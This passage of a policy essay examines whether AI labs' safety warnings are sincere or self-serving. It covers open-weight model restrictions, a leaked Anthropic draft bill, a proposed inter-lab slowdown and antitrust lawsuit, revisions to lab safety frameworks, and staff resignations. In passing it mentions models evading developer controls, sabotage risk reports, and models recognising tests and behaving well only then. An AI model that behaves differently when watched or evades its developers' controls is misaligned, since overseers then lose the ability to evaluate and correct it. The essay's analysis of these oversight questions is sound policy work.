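Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is weaker evidence for LeCun's theory than it seems. OpenAI signed, though it has much the same commercial interest in closed models. The letter was not binding, so a company secretly planning to get open models outlawed could also have signed and avoided a week of bad press. Anthropic may have refused out of conviction, or because it wanted to stay free to lobby for restrictions.

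Amodei gave his reasons in a July 27 statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He admitted that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He added that such a ban would do little for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

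He wants three other measures. The US should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects the opposite, since an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence could take years.

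Masnick writes in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", and he thinks it absurd for labs that trained on whatever text they could get to complain when others learn from their models. None of the three measures is a ban, but he has a point about their effect. The best open models are Chinese, so all three would fall heavily on Anthropic's open rivals.

The testing rule shows why harm to competition alone doesn't prove capture. Suppose a closed lab and an open lab each release a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. Both labs train their models to refuse. The closed lab also screens every request, but anyone who downloads the open model's weights can remove the training and run the model without screening. The closed model would pass a test of whether its safeguards hold, and the open one would fail. That is the right result if the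 models really can help make the virus, but if they can't, the test keeps the open lab out of the market without making anyone safer. A critic therefore has to show that the danger is small, or that the test is unfair, before the harm to competition counts as evidence of capture.

Some opponents of restrictions have no product to protect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Any rule that keeps capable models closed hinders this research, whoever benefits from the rule.

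### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's lobbying in the summer of 2026 did not look like regulatory capture. The company endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI backed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. The stronger bill would have imposed costs on Anthropic as well as its rivals, though richer companies can bear such costs more easily.

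A leak in October damaged that impression. *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the labs, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

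Shakeel Hashim, who edits an AI policy newsletter, thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), he calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and writes that it reads like business interests winning out over safety. Under the draft's "imminent" wording, a government could act against a model that was about to help with an attack, but it might struggle to act against one whose flaws would cause harm only after companies had relied on it for a year. Calvin complains that some of the language also seems designed to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments, which would leave a state unable to step in where the federal government lacked the power. Mowshowitz, who finds the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and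 weaker in others, is not sure it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove.

Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it contained proposals the company had openly advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates told reporters they were "viscerally angry". Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

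This is the best evidence for regulatory capture in the dispute, but it supports a different version from the one Sacks and LeCun describe. They accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to win harsh rules that crush small competitors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft has a revenue test of $500 million and a threshold for the computing power used in training. Tests like these normally spare start-ups. The angriest critics thought the bill was too gentle on large labs, including Anthropic. They feared that a big company would write mild rules for itself and use federal law to prevent stricter ones.

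### A slowdown agreed between competitors

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the labs to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to the labs taking a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves, but accept that a lab may slow down by itself and that the labs may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

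An essay and a few approving replies are thin evidence of an agreement. Price-fixers usually meet in private and settle on terms. The case would be much stronger if private messages showed the labs setting a timetable or a way to check on one another, or if a lab had delayed a model only because the others had promised to do the same. It would be weaker if each lab kept releasing models as fast as before, or paused for reasons of its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, thought competition among model developers looked healthy and pointed to new releases almost every week.

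The companies would have a financial reason to want a truce even if AI were perfectly safe. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a truce would let the leaders spend less while keeping their lead. Two labs that would each stop if the other did are in the same position as two members of a cartel, who both profit from restraint and are both tempted to cheat. A safety pact can be told from a cartel by its terms. It would cover particular dangerous steps, end when the safeguards were ready, and leave prices and ordinary products alone. It would also let an outsider check that the companies kept to those limits.

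Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the labs need not wait for an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had already tried to add one to a defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

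Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, because they wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (reported in Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests don't contradict each other. A lab that honestly feared a race would want regulation to slow everyone and, until it arrived, permission to slow down with its rivals. A would-be cartel would also ask for both, so the combination gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

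Most antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can, for instance, tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that argument.

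An agreement that suppresses competition may break antitrust law even if the labs meant well. But the labs may not need an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A lab that took one of Miller's paths, under official supervision, would give its critics less reason to suspect it than one that insisted on a broad exemption.

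### Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander published his reply to the cynics on October 15. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

As evidence of what outside experts think, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research given higher priority. Alexander adds that LeCun, who is not alarmed, runs a company worth $3 billion, while his fellow prizewinners Hinton and Bengio are alarmed and do not work for major AI companies.

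The survey is strong evidence that marketing departments didn't invent the danger. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are as worried as lab employees, because Alexander gives no matching figure for the employees. Nor does it show that the researchers are right, or that a lab described a particular model accurately. It also has no bearing on the draft bill or the lawsuit, because academics may fear extinction while a company uses that fear to get a law it likes.

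The early warnings are better evidence of sincerity. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence, and the transcript survives. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

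This history weakens LeCun's theory, since Amodei is unlikely to have begun in 2013 to prepare the market for a company he founded in 2021. It also partly answers the charge of collusion. Amodei wanted labs to cooperate years before he had a lead at Anthropic to protect, so the slowdown he proposed in 2026 was probably not a pretext. His motive might not matter in court, however, because an agreement can break antitrust law regardless of why it was made. Someone can also hold a belief sincerely for a decade and still, once he runs a company, come to favor the version of it that suits the company.

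The remaining claim is that the alleged plots would be stupid. President Trump unintentionally supported it when he asked why industry leaders would call for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is a good reason to doubt a conspiracy, though he took it as a sign of one. A company that wants lenient treatment from the government does not normally say its product might kill everyone. Anthropic has instead faced the June order and a series of fights with Washington.

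The argument works well against the suspicion that the warnings are advertising or part of a plan to win harsh regulation, but less well against the other suspicions. Anthropic's warnings have not ruined it. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and Faisal reports that it raised $81 billion when it went public in November. A large lab would also have good reason to want a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws, or a truce in an expensive race.

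Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in September, raises an objection that is compatible with Alexander's case for sincerity. He thinks many lab researchers sincerely fear superintelligence, and he calls that fear an "almost religious belief." But he argues that it leads them to support keeping AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly, which would deprive the public of knowledge about the technology and of tools to defend against it.

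### The critics have interests too

Critics who judge the labs by what they stand to gain should expect to be judged the same way. LeCun's AMI Labs is an open-source company that has raised €1 billion on a bet against language models. A slowdown could cost Huang's Nvidia sales to the labs, and limits on open models could cost it sales to the people who run them. Chip controls on China would close a market to it. Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the open-weights letter, also have money in AI. Fear of AI could also help the subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the labs are allowed to control safety, which is a reason to support his lawsuit.

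A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Amodei's warnings and Huang's reassurances both serve their companies' interests, and they can't both be false. Someone without a stake in such claims should still check them.

A company's interests do affect how much weight its statement deserves when nobody can check it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its maker then announces that it is. If the maker would have said so whether or not it was true, because claims of danger help sales, the reader's estimate should stay at 20%, though people tend to lower it when they discover a motive. Now suppose the announcement reduces the maker's sales, so that it would announce danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and only 30% of the time if it were not. The chance of danger then rises to about 43%.

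This is why Amodei, in his answer to Calvin, listed things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, including supporting California's AI law when regulation was unpopular, delaying Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these hurt Anthropic considerably, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice. To the extent that they did, the sacrifices are weaker evidence of what the company believes.

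The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Huang would have a commercial reason to call the risk zero whether or not he had good evidence, so his claim should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

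## The charge that the written commitments do not bind

A lab's promise to stop is better evidence of what it believes than a warning, because keeping the promise costs money. But the promise is good evidence only if the lab can't drop it once keeping it becomes expensive. Some critics who take the danger seriously think the safety frameworks don't meet this condition, since each lab writes, interprets and can replace its own. Whether they are right depends on the frameworks' wording, which is easiest to judge with a specific case in mind.

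### A model whose safeguards are not ready

Suppose a lab has trained a model that could help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a known biological weapon. The lab's filters still let some dangerous answers through, and a competent criminal gang could probably steal the weights. A rival has already released a model with the same ability and weaker filters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, would have required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for this model. These combined filters that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse with security that stops most thieves, though not a state that has singled out Anthropic. The company had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

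Since ASL-3 wasn't ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved quicker measures that gave the same assurance. For example, the company might have blocked all answers on the subject or passed such questions to a weaker model. If no such measure was good enough, it would have had to withdraw the model and, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

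That pause was narrower than commonly thought. Poor security would have stopped training, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to continue once it met the security standard, even if its filters were inadequate. The company could therefore have withheld a model from the public because of poor filters while training a stronger one.

Another footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. If a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger. It would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, put serious effort into persuading the US government to act, and get the board's approval for the change.

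The exception had grown over time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI traced its history in an analysis that gives their own views, not the institute's. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this right to cases involving any competitor with inadequate protections.

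Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological weapons, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever a rival releases. But Anthropic removed its instructions for what to do when those protections are missing, which included withdrawing the model and pausing training. GovAI's researchers find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

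The rewrite matters more for stronger models. For a model that could do the work of a large research team, and so dramatically speed up AI progress, version 2.2 required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the weights. Version 3.0 makes roughly that level of security a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment.

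Anthropic still promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In the example, a competitor has the model and has protected it badly, so neither promise applies and Anthropic may go ahead. Both promises cover only models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger them, however inadequate its safeguards were.

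If the comparison with rivals played a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the risk report. Anthropic would also have to describe its competitors' safeguards, explain how they affected its decision, and list what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old policy required it only to consult the trust about lowering its safeguards, so the new procedure is stricter in this respect, although the company's promise is weaker.

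The outcome is the same under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text. In it, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy does not list. Anthropic added this point in April and called it a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. That is true, but Anthropic could hardly break this commitment, since it only has to consider pausing.

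### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the bioweapons model would reach the High threshold. OpenAI could keep developing it with suitable security, but could not release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model like this without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to back this up.

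The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, which Anthropic's old footnote did not, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, almost any safeguards would be more protective.

The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the situation gets worse. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year is 1%, and the rival's release raises it to 3%. Most people who want a model's help with an attack can now get it, so a second badly protected model might raise the chance only to 3.2%. The second lab can truthfully say that it has added little risk. If the rival later considers better filters, it can say, also truthfully, that they would achieve little while the second lab's model is available, so the risk stays at 3.2%.

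OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attached none of the three conditions to that step.

There is a reasonable case for clauses like these. Strict filters sometimes refuse legitimate biologists, and they protect the public less if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But the clauses make each lab's safeguards depend on the behaviour of the least careful lab, the problem many people hoped written commitments would solve.

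### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic published its reasons alongside version 3.0. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, Anthropic found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish.

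The company added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes SL5, a security standard meant to protect against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

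Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the reasoning in more detail. According to GovAI's researchers, one problem with the old policy was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky also stressed how much effort it had taken to implement ASL-3.

These reasons vary in strength. Ambiguous evidence explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other people, but the old policy already required Anthropic to assume in such cases that the model had crossed the threshold. The RAND report does not settle the matter either. According to GovAI, the old policy's minimum for the most advanced research models corresponded to RAND's SL4, one level below the standard that RAND called impossible. Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum,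 but it had also promised to pause if it could not build a necessary safeguard.

Staff who know that a certain finding will halt the company's main project have an incentive not to reach it. But Anthropic could have dealt with this by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the pause made it easier for staff to reach an honest finding, but it also made that finding less consequential.

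The argument about competition is the best of them. A pause by one lab might achieve little, for the reasons that lab employees gave when Huang told the companies to stop. But any lab can make this argument, including the ones that Anthropic considers careless. It also leaves out the indirect effects of a pause. GovAI's researchers point out that if a leading lab stopped work because it thought its own model too dangerous, that would be a credible signal and might prompt governments to act. They expect much less reaction to a report in which a lab calls the risk unacceptably high and carries on.

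They also think the argument commits Anthropic to more than it has done. If only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing hard for strong regulation, and they judged in March that its efforts fell short of what its own argument requires. Karnofsky said sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". The draft federal bill that leaked in October, which safety advocates found too weak, did not help Anthropic's case.

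### Was it ever a promise?

Karnofsky's description of the change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause understates what Anthropic had written. In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and explicitly said it would pause training if its security fell short. The exception for rivals was in a footnote on page 13.

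GovAI's researchers divide the blame in a similar way. They write that the commitment had always been conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct people who believed so. Some of those people now trust the company less and have less reason to believe the promises that replaced the old ones. The researchers understand this reaction but largely accept Anthropic's justification.

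Their own view of version 3.0 began as "rather negative" and improved as they studied it. They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment to pause and honored it, which they already thought unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment and say why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

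That list leaves out a middle option, which the researchers themselves suggest elsewhere. Anthropic could have replaced the pause with smaller promises that it was able to keep regardless of what its rivals did. The researchers mention a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, and a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They think both would burden the company relatively little.

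Anthropic offered more openness instead. Besides its risk reports, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. By April, Anthropic had met two of them. One was to launch its ambitious security research projects, which is easier than making them succeed, but the company then replaced this goal with more detailed ones. GovAI's researchers welcome the roadmap and the reports but note that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public versions.

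The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. The company says the policy forced it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also put ASL-3 into effect for the relevant models in May 2025, by its own account with a reasonable burden. The commitment therefore had force while keeping it was manageable. Anthropic withdrew the parts it expected to be too burdensome before it had to keep or break them, so nobody can know whether it would have paused.

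### Thresholds that move

A lab can also loosen a commitment by changing the threshold that triggers it. One case from February 2026 looks bad for Anthropic. Under version 2.2, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to argue, with evidence, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

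On February 10, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

Crossing the threshold would have required little extra work from Anthropic, although the timing invites the suspicion that the company removed a line it was about to cross. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already built, and the written case about misalignment. On the day of its announcement, the company published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which it had promised to do even if the model stayed below the threshold. Version 3.0 then made regular risk reports compulsory but removed the duty to show that the risk was *acceptable*. Anthropic now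 has to describe the risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it.

The remaining threshold for automated research has also changed several times. Under version 2.2, a model would cross it if it could bring about two years of progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the gains from better methods. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for the leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold growth a year, or 35 × 35 over two years, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold increase.

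Version 3.0 kept the test of two years' progress in one year, but readers could not tell whether Anthropic meant the progress of AI or the productivity of its researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of AI. That is probably a harder test to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

In July, Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if it merely keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose AI has been improving ninefold a year and a chip shortage would have cut this to threefold, but AI systems do enough of the research to keep the rate at ninefold. The rate has not doubled, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on that ground. Yet progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the AI systems' work, because a ninefold improvement would have taken two years at the threefold rate.

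Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that steady progress doesn't suggest this. The aim is coherent, but the company's remaining promises to delay a model and the rule that makes outside review compulsory in some cases both depend on this threshold. Setting it higher also postpones those duties.

Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that the harm it feared from biological weapons would require many people to have access to an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the filters than through theft by one of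 a few employees. But outsiders had no easy way to tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or removed a requirement it could not meet in time.

Some revisions have strengthened the commitments, however. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. In July it began to require a public notice wherever it removes material from a risk report. The July revision also weakened a commitment. Anthropic had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows.

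### What OpenAI leaves to its own judgement

OpenAI has revised its framework less often, but it left more of the important decisions open from the start. The table separates what OpenAI must do under the 2025 text from what it decides for itself.

| Step | What OpenAI must do | What OpenAI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run automated tests on every model the framework covers before release | Whether a borderline model is covered |
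| Release at the High threshold | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | How much risk may remain |
| Development at the Critical threshold | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | What counts as adequate |
| Internal advice | Send the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to leadership | Whether to accept the recommendation |
| Outside testing | Nothing in every case | Whether a model warrants it, and whether good testers are available |
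| Publication | Release test results and its reasons for major releases | What to summarise or remove |

The strength of OpenAI's commitment depends mostly on the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new text clearer than the old one and much better on misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

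OpenAI requires its staff to identify each way a model could cause severe harm, choose a safeguard for it, and set a level of effectiveness that the safeguard must reach. That is more demanding than a general promise to be careful. But the staff set those levels for each release, so someone reading OpenAI's framework can't work out in advance whether a given model would pass.

The commentary also expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI drew its thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. The cyber threshold matters more than the others because it is the only High threshold that directly requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. For a model that reaches High only in AI self-improvement, the corresponding entry requires only security controls.

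The rule for Critical models was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but allowed other work to continue under stricter isolation and monitoring. Readers of the phrase "halt further development" might have expected all work to stop. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet established that the model was Critical, and that it had by then specified stronger controls. The wording allows either reading because OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to end a halt.

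The framework was also out of date. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin reported that, eleven days after the Astra warning, the company was still rewriting it. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documents that it now wants before continuing certain training runs. Its practice had become stricter than its written rules, which is better than the reverse, but OpenAI can abandon a practice more quietly than a published rule.

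### What the law adds

For most of the frameworks' history, a lab that broke its own rules risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and makes it illegal for them to break it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids these developers to make false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks. They must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

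SB 53 allows a developer to change its safety framework, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a lab for breaking its current framework, but not for replacing a strict promise with a weaker one. The law permits changes like Anthropic's February rewrite, which the company published with a long explanation.

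The labs have also put their legal obligations in separate documents. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements in a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices that go beyond the law, and wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements. An official who wanted to enforce a promise in one of the voluntary documents might first have to show that it belongs to the framework that the law requires, which could make the promises critics care about most the hardest to enforce.

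New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's law. The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, and a code of practice describes how they can meet those duties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty.

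Enforcement could encourage vaguer promises if the law lets the labs decide what to promise. A company can be penalized for breaking the promise "we will pause", but "we would strongly consider pausing" is almost impossible to break, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the second wording. Legislators can counter this by setting some of the content themselves. The European code already does so to a degree, which may be why the document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation, although the company's own framework does not.

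## Former staff and safety researchers who say the labs do too little

Published frameworks and laws show what a lab has promised. Employees also know how their colleagues talk about the danger, and several who left in 2026 said that the labs don't behave as if they believed their own warnings. These former employees are good witnesses to what they saw at work, but their forecasts of what AI will do are informed guesses, which people outside the labs can also make.

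### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026).

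Coxon argued that the labs' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread.

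He has less evidence about Anthropic than the thread suggests. In an Axios interview the next day (*Scoop*, 2026), he said he had worked there for only four months, so most of his three years were at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

When Coxon wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, he meant that building such systems in a race is irresponsible even if everyone follows the rules. He was not reporting a skipped test or a broken rule, and someone can accept or reject his judgement without having worked at a lab.

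He did have first-hand knowledge of how models behave in tests and what lab leaders say in private. He told Axios that models knowing when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That matters for safety protocols because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words to sound sensible in the press. If he is right, the labs' public statements understate how worried their leaders are, whereas people who call the warnings a sales pitch believe the statements exaggerate it.

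Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. Some sceptics suspected a planned campaign because the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. paddo replies that the timing reflected an ordinary press embargo. Even if Coxon planned the announcement, he probably meant it, since he gave up shares to make it.

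Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, left on February 9, 2026. NE Herald's *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* quotes his letter, which warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI. Researchers have also left Google over safety, according to Axios. They had worked there for years, and their shares had presumably vested.

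### What his colleagues and Amodei replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread that Coxon was correct, and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. paddo reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution".

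Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction got most of the attention, but his remark about whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence. Nobody can measure that chance, and other experts give very different numbers. Hubinger is among the people best placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and his employer had good reason to prefer that he say the opposite.

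A lab could reply that it doesn't need a finished plan yet, because it hasn't built a superintelligence and its current safeguards are meant for current models. That is reasonable as long as the lab will stop if it gets close to building one without a finished plan. In February, Anthropic withdrew its clearest promise to stop in that situation.

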